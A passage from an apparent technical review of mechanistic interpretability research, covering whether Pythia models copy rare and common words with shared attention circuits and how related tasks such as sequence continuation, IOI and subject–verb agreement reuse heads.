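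All the words in a sequence come from one frequency band, in which the most common words are about 3.5 times as frequent as the least common. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured frequency by counting how often each word occurs in the Pile, the 300 billion tokens of text that EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on.

| Band | Occurrences per million tokens | Accuracy of Pythia 70M | Accuracy of Pythia 1.4B |
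|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3 to 4.5 | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| Medium | 4.5 to 15 | 40.0% | 97.0% |
| High | 15 to 54 | 50.2% | 99.0% |
| Very high | 54 to 186 | 67.0% | 99.4% |
| Control | mixed | 59.6% | 98.4% |

Rare words also tend to be longer, and more of them have capital letters. To separate these properties from frequency, the researchers kept only whole lower-case words in unaccented Latin letters and gave every band the same mix of word lengths. This left 703 words per band. An even rarer band had only 97 suitable words, so they analysed it separately. For the control condition, they sampled from all 2,812 words in proportion to their frequency.

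Each condition had three independent draws, each with freshly sampled words and 1,500 new sequences. Five models, five conditions and three draws gave 75 searches with ACDC, which prunes one edge at a time. Each model had a single pruning threshold, chosen on the control condition and used for every band, so differences between bands cannot come from different thresholds.

In basic checks, each circuit copied better than 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing it left the model with an accuracy of at most 0.44 per cent. In the four models above 70M, word frequency made little difference to the full model's accuracy, so the rare-word task was not simply too hard for them.

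### Signs of separate circuits

In every model, two circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than two from the same band. The overlap would be equal if frequency had no effect on the search.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Edges, low band | Edges, very high band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 389 | 419 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 1,451 | 1,331 |
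| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 3,976 | 3,296 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 967 | 847 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 2,567 | 2,024 |

Two circuits from the same band share more edges than two from different bands. The difference is statistically reliable but small, at 8 to 55 edges in circuits of roughly 400 to 4,000 edges each. Most of the variation comes from repeating the search. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three draws from a band.

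This instability has little effect on how well the circuits copy. When the researchers tested each circuit on another draw from its own band, its accuracy averaged 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on the original draw, depending on the model. This baseline shows that two circuits can share few edges and still work equally well on the same kind of words.

The larger models' instability may partly result from memory limits on sample size. ACDC used 256 examples per search in the two smallest models but only 64 in Pythia 1.4B, and a smaller sample should make the choice of edges noisier. Sample size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers' later grammar experiment used 128 examples in every model and the overlap within a band still fell from 0.91 in the smallest model to 0.59 in the largest.

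In the four larger models, the low-band circuits were bigger than the very-high-band ones. With three draws per band, however, the variation in size was not significant after correction for multiple tests, so it does not establish that rare words need a larger circuit.

Circuits from rarer words also transferred better to common words than the reverse. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the low and medium bands scored 92.1 per cent on words from the two common bands, while circuits from the common bands scored 71.7 per cent on the rarer words. The other models differed in the same direction, by 4.7 to 13.8 points.

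That 20-point difference in Pythia 1.4B combines two effects. Rarer words were harder even for circuits found on them, which scored 79.9 per cent on the low band and 85.9 per cent on the medium band. The common-word circuits scored around ten points lower on the same words. On common words, the rare-word circuits did no worse than the common-word circuits, which scored 89.5 and 91.9 per cent on their own bands.

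The common-word circuits therefore lacked something that helps with rarer words. They were also about a sixth smaller, so they may have contained less of a mechanism shared by all bands. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what the extra edges in the larger circuits do.

### Do the additional edges serve only one band?

To find out, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the strict core, which is the set of edges that the search selected in all five conditions, and added further edges from one band's circuit. They then calculated the transfer efficiency, which is the gain in accuracy on other bands divided by the gain on that band.

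| Model | Accuracy of strict core | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands | Transfer efficiency | Accuracy of whole circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.295 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% | 0.417 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.618 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% | 0.922 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.514 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% | 0.964 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.417 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% | 0.931 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.124 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% | 0.879 |

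The added edges raised accuracy on other bands nearly as much as on their own. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 0.010 to 0.028.

The paper defines the added edges as those found in only one condition, but the test probably added every edge outside the core, including those found in three or four conditions. In every row, the core's accuracy plus the gain on its own band equals the whole circuit's accuracy to within 0.001. Edges from a single condition are unlikely to restore full accuracy so exactly, and the paper says elsewhere that they contribute almost nothing.

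If so, transfer efficiency compares whole circuits and doesn't isolate the edges unique to one band. The high values still show that a circuit found on one band works well on the others. For the unique edges, recurrence across draws is better evidence, because an edge needed to copy rare words should turn up in every search that uses rare words. In each model, 87 to 93 per cent of the unique edges appeared in only one of the three draws and about 1 per cent appeared in all three, whereas 57 to 82 per cent of the strict core appeared in all three.

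The strict core is a poor measure of what the bands share, especially in Pythia 1.4B, where it has only 14 per cent of the whole circuit's accuracy. It excludes many useful edges because an edge must appear in all five noisy searches to be included. For example, if each search independently had an 80 per cent chance of keeping a useful edge, that edge would appear in all five only 33 per cent of the time, but in at least three 94 per cent of the time.

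Edges found in at least three of the five conditions did much better than the strict core. In the models above 70M, adding them closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between the strict core and the whole circuit. There are therefore probably few important edges that serve only the low and medium bands, because such edges would appear in at most two conditions and be left out of this set.

The majority rule is worse at excluding edges that serve only common words. Judging by the midpoints of the bands, more than 90 per cent of the words in the control condition come from the high and very high bands. An edge useful only for common words could therefore appear in the circuits for those two bands and the control, and so count as shared by a majority.

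### The same heads with different connections

The strict core contains many of the heads that the induction account predicts. In every model, previous-token heads were more common in the core than among the other heads. In Pythia 1.4B, all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the target were in the core. The edges found in only one condition came disproportionately from heads that attend to the marker at the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

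Source-level evaluation also suggests that the bands share components. Keeping all of the core components' outgoing edges clean raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 points in Pythia 70M and 85 points in Pythia 1.4B, so those components can copy words from every band when all their connections are available. The searches differ mostly in which connections ACDC keeps.

The shared components are spread across many attention heads. The circuits in Pythia 1.4B contained only 2.8 per cent of the model's edges, but those edges involved 44 per cent of its heads, or about 170 out of 384. In Pythia 70M, the share of heads was 85 per cent. The result is much stronger evidence that rare and common words share a mechanism than that this mechanism is located in a few heads.

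Interchange interventions, which don't rely on a circuit search, led to the same conclusion. The researchers took the residual stream at the final position from a sequence in one band and put it into a sequence from another. In the models above 70M, the output followed the source sequence about 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and this rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between same-band and cross-band pairs.

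These swaps worked best late in the network, for example at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia 410M. As a check, the researchers also made swaps within a single band at every layer, which had no effect in the first three layers. The residual stream may already hold the answer by the later layers, so different heads could still have produced it for different bands.

A simple linear classifier could identify a word's frequency band from the residual stream 59 to 74 per cent of the time at the best layer, against 20 per cent by chance. The model evidently distinguishes rare words from common ones without using separate circuits to copy them.

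### A small advantage on the home band

Circuits did slightly better on the token-frequency band where ACDC had found them. This advantage was statistically significant in all five models under resample ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the test with zero and mean ablation and concluded that resampling had probably caused the advantage.

| Model | Advantage under resample ablation | Under zero ablation | Under mean ablation |
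|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 2.3 points | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Pythia 160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia 1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The evidence for this explanation is thin, because Pythia 160M is the only model in which zero ablation gave a clear gain and no home advantage. Zero ablation left the three largest models too weak to show any advantage, and in Pythia 70M the added edges lowered accuracy.

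Under mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model. In the three largest models it was bigger than under resampling, but the results varied too much between circuits for a firm conclusion, and the strict core itself almost stopped working. A significant result under one ablation and a non-significant result under another doesn't show that the two results conflict, a point Bayat Makou and colleagues also make about their grammar experiment.

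The circuits found with EAP-IG, the gradient-based search, also did slightly better on their own band. Once the researchers had enlarged the circuits to recover at least half of the full model's accuracy, the advantage ranged from 0.8 to 4.6 points across all five models. It may therefore be real, but it is small compared with how well the circuits perform on every band.

### Could the method have found two circuits?

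A fair test needs two distinct circuits, and changing the copying task did not produce them. The models could not copy backwards, so that version had no circuit to find. They could still copy without the ten filler words, and in Pythia 160M the circuit for this version overlapped with the standard one by 0.539, slightly less than circuits from different bands overlapped with each other. But transfer was again high, at 96.7 per cent.

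The researchers therefore built the two-rule control described earlier, in which a cue determines whether a small model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different correct answers.

Ten models, differing only in their random starting point, were trained on an even mixture of the two rules, and seven reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on both. A model also had to pass an ablation test before any circuit search. Removing the attention heads in the last three layers had to impair copying but not recall from the table, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers had to do the reverse.

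In the six models that passed, the circuits for the two rules overlapped little, and neither worked well on the other's rule. A circuit was right 99.9 per cent of the time on its own rule and 57.7 per cent on the other. The test compared the correct answer with the one the other rule would give, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

The failure makes sense because the recall circuit lacks the heads that search the prompt, and the copying circuit lacks the MLP connections that retrieve answers from the table. The copying circuits were also larger, with 73 to 91 edges compared with 29 to 47 for the recall circuits, but the size difference alone could not have prevented transfer in both directions.

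The control doesn't show how small a difference the procedure would detect. A pretrained model might use mostly the same heads for all words, with one or two extra heads for rare ones. That difference would be much harder to detect than a clean division between attention and MLP blocks.

### The same comparison with grammar

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested subject–verb agreement. For "The curtains near the scaffold", a model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearer noun is singular. Both nouns come from the same frequency band, and the two possible answers stay the same throughout. The model must carry the subject's grammatical number to the end of the phrase, so the task helps test whether the result is specific to copying.

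The main comparison used the low, medium and high bands, each with 117 pairs of singular and plural nouns matched for length. These are the results:

| Model | Average edges | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Home advantage | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 30 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.8 points | 94% |
| Pythia 160M | 99 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 99% |
| Pythia 410M | 133 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1.9 | 94% |
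| Pythia 1B | 151 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.8 | 96% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 386 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 1.1 | 98% |

The circuits again varied in structure between conditions but transferred well from one to another. Pythia 410M was the only model whose circuits performed better on the condition they were found in by a statistically significant margin. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered, on average, 99.6 to 103.8 per cent of the whole circuits' accuracy. Recovery can exceed 100 per cent because combining searches can restore useful edges that a single search missed.

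Two of the copying results did not replicate. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger than those for common nouns. The unequal transfer was also reversed in four of the five models, where common-noun circuits did better on rare nouns than rare-noun circuits did on common nouns. This fits the idea that the unequal transfer in copying came from circuit size rather than from a general property of rare words.

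The replication left out the original experiment's interchange interventions, EAP-IG and source-level evaluation. Its frequency bands are also less exact, because the researchers assigned each noun to a band by its singular form, and plurals are typically about one band rarer.

### Predictions for rare words settle later

Token frequency did clearly affect how predictions develop through the layers. The researchers measured this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after each layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. They recorded the depth at which the prediction settled close to its final form.

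Rare words settled at later layers in all five models. In Pythia 1.4B, the delay was about seven of 24 layers. The logit lens can mislead because earlier layers may represent information differently from the last one, so the researchers also trained a correction for each layer. With these corrections, the delay remained, though in Pythia 1.4B it shrank to about five layers.

The extracted circuits settled at almost the same depth as the full models, so the search did not create the effect. The MLP blocks in the later layers contributed slightly more for rare words, but in the models above 70M the overall division of work between components changed by only 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points across bands. The cause of the effect is unknown. Perhaps the models give common words a higher probability by default, so the copying heads must contribute more before a rare word becomes the top prediction.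 That would delay the answer without requiring a different circuit.

*No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) reported a similar result for neurons in the final MLP layer of Pythia models and of GPT-2 XL, a comparison model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The neurons that provided extra processing for rare tokens were scattered through the layer, and the model reached them through the same attention patterns it used for other tokens. This result concerns rare tokens in general text, so it supports the copying result only indirectly.

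### Differences the study could have missed

The circuit search could not detect whether rare and common words use the same edge at different token positions. The researchers checked this with gradient estimates and found a small but statistically reliable difference in where shared edges mattered. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the edges' position profiles was 0.978 to 0.990 across frequency bands and 0.981 to 0.995 within them. The researchers did not run a new search with separate decisions for each position, so they could not test whether this difference affects copying. They also did not divide heads or MLP blocks into smaller features.

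The transfer test could also have missed small effects. It had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a home advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are optimistic because the calculation treats the 15 comparisons in each model as independent, although many share circuits and test data.

The copying experiment also tested a limited range of words, excluding digits, word fragments and capitalised names. Its rare words were not very rare in absolute terms. At 1.3 occurrences per million, a word appears nearly 400,000 times in 300 billion tokens. In the separate analysis of the rarest band, which did not match word lengths, even the least frequent words had appeared more than 100,000 times. This gives a model many chances to fit a shared copying circuit to such words, so the results may not hold for tokens it has seen only a few dozen times.

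## Do numbers, month names, languages and related tasks use the same heads?

When a model copies a word, it outputs a token from its input, so one head can treat rare and common words alike. Tokens that differ in meaning are harder to handle together. "4" follows "3" and "April" follows "March", but a model could learn these as two unrelated lists, or it could convert both "3" and "March" to "third in its list", move forward one place, and convert the result back to a numeral or a month. The middle step could then run in the same heads for both sets, while other parts of the model did the conversions.

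The main studies of whether related tasks share heads date from 2023 and 2024. They used models trained on ordinary text and found a lot of sharing. Li and Subramani have since found that circuits for unrelated tasks can also overlap heavily, which makes some of the earlier results harder to interpret.

### Numerals, number words and months

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) compared how GPT-2 small continues sequences of months, numerals and number words. A typical month prompt listed people born in February, March and April, and stopped where "May" should come next. The numeral and number-word prompts used the same sentences with the months replaced.

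To make the corrupted inputs, the researchers replaced each member of the sequence with a random member of the same set. They then removed components one at a time, keeping any whose removal took the circuit's score below 80 per cent of the full model's. The score was the logit of the next member minus the logit of the last member in the prompt.

Four heads were important in all three tasks, and a fifth in two of them:

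| Head | Apparent role | Loss on numerals | Loss on number words | Loss on months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Detects repeated tokens | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 1.5 | Links members of the same set | 28% | 19% | none reported |
| 4.4 | Links neighbouring members that are in order | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | Carries information about the sequence to the last position | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | Reads the last member and promotes the next | 35% | 28% | 43% |

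To separate the roles of heads 1.5 and 4.4, Lan and colleagues used prompts that contained months in order and numerals out of order. Head 1.5 linked months with months and numerals with numerals. Head 4.4 linked only the months, so it seems to respond to the items' order as well as their type.

Head 0.1 is probably not specific to sequences. The prompts repeat most of their words from one sentence to the next, and this head responds to any repetition. It also belongs to the known circuit for indirect object identification (IOI).

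The researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks as well, with everything outside it ablated. The table gives the score as a percentage of the full model's:

| Circuit found on | Tested on numerals | Tested on number words | Tested on months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81 | 48 | 114 |
| Number words | 87 | 81 | 104 |
| Months | 44 | 32 | 80 |
| IOI | −7 | −16 | −9 |

The numerals circuit works better on months than the months circuit does, but the months circuit works badly on numerals. The number-words circuit works well on every task and contains all but one of the heads in the numerals circuit. The three tasks seem more likely to use larger or smaller parts of one mechanism than to use three separate mechanisms. The frequency-band circuits for copying transferred unequally in a similar way.

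The IOI circuit in the last row is a useful control because it includes all 12 of the model's MLP blocks and head 0.1, but none of the other four heads listed above. It scored below zero on every sequence, meaning it favoured repeating the last member over giving the next one. The MLP blocks and head 0.1 are therefore not enough to continue a sequence, and some of the attention heads in the sequence circuits must contribute something that the IOI heads cannot.

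### What the shared part leaves out

Head 9.1 seems to move the sequence forward, but its output differs between sets of tokens. When Lan and colleagues passed single tokens through its OV circuit, the next member of the sequence was among the five tokens with the highest logits for 87 per cent of numerals and 91 per cent of number words, compared with about 3 per cent for an average head.

When given a month, the head did not produce the next one. For "August", its top tokens included "eighth" and "ninth". Yet removing the head lowered the score on months by 43 per cent. The head may supply the position in the list, which a later component then turns into a month. MLP block 9, which comes straight after the head, is a plausible candidate for that component, because the right answer usually appeared in the logit lens only after that block.

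The design of the experiment makes any such conversion hard to detect. The corrupted version of a months prompt still contains months, so a component that records "this is a list of months" carries nearly the same signal in both versions, and the search can drop it with little effect on the score. The score also compares only two members of the set, so a circuit that made "fifth" the top prediction could score well as long as it put "May" above "April". The overlap between these circuits is therefore evidence that the model uses shared components to handle order, but it provides little evidence about how the model chooses between a month and a numeral.

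In Llama-2 7B, a much larger comparison model, three heads were important for all three kinds of sequence, and their attention patterns partly matched those in GPT-2 small. The complete circuits had less in common, as only 16 of the 86 attention heads in the numerals circuit were also in both of the other circuits. Some of this difference may be noise, since Lan and colleagues used a shorter search for this model and did not try to find minimal circuits.

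### Successor heads and the position in a list

In the same year, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads like 9.1 in models of 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models. They tested heads on eight ordered sets: numerals up to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", letters, days, months, and the abbreviations of days and months. For each token t, they calculated

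logits = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E · t)

Here W_E turns the token into a vector, MLP₀ is the first MLP block, W_OV is the head's OV circuit and W_U turns the result into logits. Together, these give the head's direct effect on the output if it attends only to that token. A head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. To count as a successor head, it must pass for more than half of the tokens.

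This definition is looser than it sounds. Numerals make up about two thirds of the listed tokens, so a head could qualify without passing the test for any month. A head could also pass the test for "February" while giving "third" a much higher logit than "March", because the test compares months only with other months. Gould and colleagues also plotted the results for each set separately, and these plots are more informative than the overall score about whether the sets share heads.

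Their stronger evidence concerns the vectors that the head reads. In Pythia 1.4B, a comparison model, they tested whether the vector for a token after the first MLP block is roughly the sum of two parts:

vector for "February" ≈ (second in its list) + (month)

They learned one linear map to extract the position and another to extract the set. They could then combine the position of one token with the set of another and see which token resulted. On pairs held out from training, the result was always correct. They also tried Roman numerals, which had not been among the training tokens:

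| Position taken from | Set taken from | Resulting token |
|---|---|---|
| III | Monday | Wednesday |
| III | January | March |
| VIII | January | August |
| V | January | February |
| I | January | September |

The last two rows are errors. V is the 22nd letter of the alphabet and I is the ninth, so the map seems to have processed them as letters. There is no 22nd month, and the result for V was the second month.

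That error fits the finding that the model partly represents a number by its last digit. Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector down into a small number of active features. Numerals ending in the same digit, such as 3, 13 and 23, often shared the feature that mattered most to the successor head. They also trained a linear classifier to read the last digit from the vectors of numerals. It was correct for 94 of 102 tokens from the other seven sets, none of which were in its training data.

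Numerals and months share a representation of position, and one head can act on it. However, when Gould and colleagues gave the successor head their recombined vectors, the head did not always produce the next member of the sequence. The two-part sum is a better description of how the model stores these tokens than of everything the head reads.

Days and months raise a further problem because they are cyclic. Sunday is the seventh day, so adding one gives eight, which matches no day. A shared "add one" step therefore has to be combined with a mechanism that accounts for the length of the cycle. The current version of Lan and colleagues' paper cites Engels and colleagues (2024), who found evidence that models represent days and months non-linearly. A single linear scale of positions would not capture that structure.

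Lan and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B on some questions of this kind, such as which month comes nine months after April. Removing the three important sequence heads made the model fail on 37 per cent of the questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 13 per cent when three random heads were removed. This suggests that the sequence heads contribute to calendar arithmetic, although the model could still answer most of those questions without them.

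### Choosing a name and choosing a colour

Numerals and months are both ordered lists. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks with less in common, using GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. In the first task, indirect object identification (IOI), the prompt says that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the model should predict "Matthew". In the second, Colored Objects, the prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the pencil's colour. Both tasks require the model to pick one of several candidates from the prompt and copy it.

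| Step | Choosing the name | Choosing the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Find the repeat | Heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice | Heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice |
| Guide the choice | Inhibition heads steer attention away from "Robert" | Content-gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about |
| Copy | Mover heads attend to "Matthew" and copy it | Mover heads attend to "blue" and copy it |

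The two tasks used many of the same heads in their first and last steps. Merullo and colleagues took the top 2 per cent of heads at each stage of their search and found 32 heads across the two circuits, of which 25 (78 per cent) were in both. Three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the logit of the repeated name were only in the IOI circuit, and three content-gatherer heads were only in the Colored Objects circuit. Random sets of the same sizes as the circuits (29 and 28 heads) would overlap by about 4 per cent in this model.

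On the colour task, GPT-2 medium nearly always chose one of the three colours in the question, but it was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. Adjusting four heads so that the circuit behaved as it does on names raised accuracy to 93.7 per cent. The later heads also changed as expected from the IOI circuit.

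This intervention is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78 per cent figure. The mover heads evidently respond to the same kind of signal whether the candidates are names or colours. But it doesn't show that the unaltered model uses inhibition to choose colours. Replacing the output of the inhibition heads with their output on another input improved performance by 1 to 3 per cent, so if anything their normal output made the model worse at the task.

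### English and Spanish verbs

A model that has learned two languages might also use the same heads to apply a grammatical rule in both. The experiments on cloned languages found little sharing of facts, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied a simple rule in two real languages, English and Spanish. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, they traced how Gemma 2B, another comparison model, matches a verb to a singular or plural subject. The sentences had a clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The executives that embarrassed the manager have".

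In both languages, head 13.7 had a large effect on the choice of verb. Head 17.4 also favoured the correct verb, while head 17.7 worked against it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that a single direction in head 13.7's output at the last position separated singular subjects from plural ones. Neurons in the MLP blocks that follow respond to this direction. One neuron in layer 13 promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

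They then took the direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model switched to the plural verb. Subtracting the direction from the head's output on sentences with plural subjects made the model switch to the singular verb. In both cases, the other top predictions stayed mostly the same. The head therefore marks number in a form that works for both languages.

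The languages shared less of the last step. The MLP block in layer 17 contributed much more in Spanish than in English, and some of its neurons were specific to languages other than English. The work is divided similarly for months and numerals, where a head supplies something general and later MLP blocks may turn it into the right word.

The researchers found a similar head in Gemma 7B and in Gemma 2 2B, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction completely reversed the prediction only for plural subjects. They did not test other model families, and two European languages with similar agreement rules are more likely to share a head than less similar languages are.

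*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) includes Swedish, which is a useful comparison because its present-tense verbs do not change with the subject. If a component responds as strongly to a change of subject in Swedish as in Spanish, it probably tracks the subject for some wider purpose than choosing the verb form.

### When unrelated tasks overlap

Li and Subramani argue that studies of shared circuits often omit a basic check of what the shared components do. A component that appears in two circuits may carry out an algorithm common to both tasks, or the model may need it for every task. Counting the shared components does not distinguish these cases.

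One study used six tasks of its own, including addition, logic puzzles, indirect object identification (IOI) and school science questions. It used EAP-IG, a gradient-based search, to find circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks. The circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, and in the two Gemma 2 models the circuits for logic and IOI were identical. Removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit did.

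The main reason is that most of the components the circuits share are MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which only 26 are MLP blocks. The search kept the top tenth for each example, about 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. If two circuits each contain 24 of the same 26 blocks, they must have at least 22 in common. Their overlap would be about 0.85 even if the search had chosen the blocks at random, so a chance level calculated from all 234 components would be far too low.

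In Llama-3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, whose behaviour also looks general:

- Head 4.10 sent about three quarters of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task.
- Head 9.21 attended unusually strongly to the answer labels in the multiple-choice tasks.
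- Head 15.18 attended to whatever the task was about. Digits received 34 per cent of its attention in addition, and names received 47 per cent in IOI.

Addition and indirect object identification (IOI) both use head 15.18, and the head has a similar role in each, but the two tasks clearly don't use the same algorithm. Studies that only count shared heads could therefore mistake different algorithms for the same one.

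The search method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching, which replaces some gradients with simpler rules. For the same task, the EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits overlapped by only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

### Are the attention heads specific to a task?

If general MLP blocks cause most of the overlap, the attention heads might still differ between tasks. Li and Subramani found that heads were mostly in the parts of the circuits that two tasks did not share. But they then removed only the components that were in one task's circuit and not in the other's, and for most tasks this harmed the task itself no more than it harmed the others.

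Addition was the exception. Removing the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks. But this is not clear evidence for specialised heads either, because the addition circuit in the two Gemma models contained no attention heads. The components found only in that circuit must therefore have been MLP blocks in those models.

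Comparing the two search methods gives only weak evidence about whether related tasks use the same heads. In the Gemma models, relevance patching produced circuits with many more attention heads than the other method did, and the extra harm from removing a task's own circuit rose from about 1 percentage point to 13. In the Llama and Qwen models, where many circuits consisted mostly of heads under both methods, the extra harm stayed below 3 points.

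Even those results may understate how specific the heads are. In Llama-3.2 3B, a typical example's circuit included 17 to 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks, depending on the task. Removing that many blocks would damage almost any behaviour, and the damage could hide a smaller effect of removing the heads. A better test would leave all the MLP blocks in place, remove only the heads that two related tasks share, and check whether performance drops less on a third, unrelated task than on those two.

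This objection does not apply equally to the earlier studies. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, so shared MLP blocks cannot have inflated the 78 per cent overlap they found. They also note that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. Lan and colleagues used an unrelated circuit as a control, and it failed on every sequence. Ferrando and Costa-jussà changed one direction in a head's output, and the verb changed as they had predicted. That result would not be explained by a component that is merely useful for every task.

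Lan and colleagues also suggest that sequence tasks and arithmetic share circuits, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they removed the 80 to 90 attention heads of a sequence circuit from Llama-2 7B, the model failed on 92 to 100 per cent of two-digit additions and subtractions. When they removed 100 random heads instead, it failed on only 20 to 33 per cent. They could be right, but the sequence circuits may just contain more of the heads that every task needs. Removing heads from the circuit of an unrelated task would be a better control for that possibility than removing random heads.

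### The same heads on altered prompts

The same heads can also work differently on two prompts for the same task. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests GPT-2 small on altered IOI prompts. In the usual account, the circuit finds the name that occurs twice, suppresses it and outputs the other one. One variant starts with a prompt in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives someone a drink, and inserts "Mary was happy" between the two events. Both names then occur twice, so the rule gives no answer. In a second variant, the correct name occurs three times.

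The model still tended to choose "Mary", though less strongly. The circuit found on ordinary prompts did better than the full model:

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Correct name twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Correct name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The ablation caused this improvement. The original circuit keeps the connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repeats. When the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, they cut the connections from the second "Mary" to those heads. The circuit could then detect only that "John" was repeated, so it correctly suppressed "John" every time. In the full model, both repeats reach those heads, and one of the inhibition heads, 8.6, divides its attention about equally between the two names.

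Nainani and colleagues restored the missing connections, which brought the ratios to about 0.77 and 0.78. The new circuits used the same 26 heads as the original. They had 120 and 130 edges instead of 110, so the overlap with the original was 92 and 85 per cent. The overlap is high partly because the researchers built the new circuits by adding to the old one. But they also repeated the search for important heads on the altered prompts and found no new ones.

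The added connections run through the same heads but have the opposite effect. A repeat-detecting head makes the correct answer more likely when it responds to the second "John", but when it responds to the second "Mary", its signal causes the inhibition heads to suppress the correct answer. The 100 per cent overlap of heads doesn't reflect this difference.

Li and Subramani found a similar difference between individual IOI prompts. They used sparse autoencoders to divide the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B into features, and identified 256 that were important in at least half of the prompts. Removing all 256 left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing the most important features for each prompt reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the common features represent the wording of the template, while the features that select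 the name vary from prompt to prompt.

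## Why would one algorithm be spread over several heads?

Two heads are enough for induction, but trained models often use more, and removing any one of them may do little harm. Some of this spreading occurs because an attention layer adds up its heads' outputs, so many different ways of dividing the computation among them can produce the same total.

### When only the sum matters

For two heads in the same layer, the combined output at position i is

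output at i = Σⱼ A₁(i, j) · W₁ · xⱼ + Σⱼ A₂(i, j) · W₂ · xⱼ

where A₁ and A₂ are the heads' attention patterns, W₁ and W₂ are their OV matrices and xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. If both heads have the same pattern A, this simplifies to

output at i = Σⱼ A(i, j) · (W₁ + W₂) · xⱼ

If two heads in the same layer always have the same attention pattern, their combined output depends only on the sum of their OV matrices, W₁ and W₂. Adding a matrix D to W₁ and subtracting it from W₂ therefore leaves the output unchanged on every text. D must keep both matrices within the heads' rank limit, where rank is the number of independent directions a matrix can carry. For a head with 64 internal dimensions, that limit is 64.

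As a small example, take a residual stream of two numbers, the first for words and the second for digits, and two heads that can each carry only one direction. Copying both kinds of token requires the identity matrix, which has rank 2, so the heads have to share the job. They could do so in either of these ways (a slash separates the rows of a matrix):

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
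| Split A: OV matrix | (1, 0 / 0, 0) | (0, 0 / 0, 1) | (1, 0 / 0, 1) |
| Output for a word, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Output for a digit, (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Split B: OV matrix | (½, ½ / ½, ½) | (½, −½ / −½, ½) | (1, 0 / 0, 1) |
| Output for a word, (1, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, −½) | (1, 0) |
| Output for a digit, (0, 1) | (½, ½) | (−½, ½) | (0, 1) |

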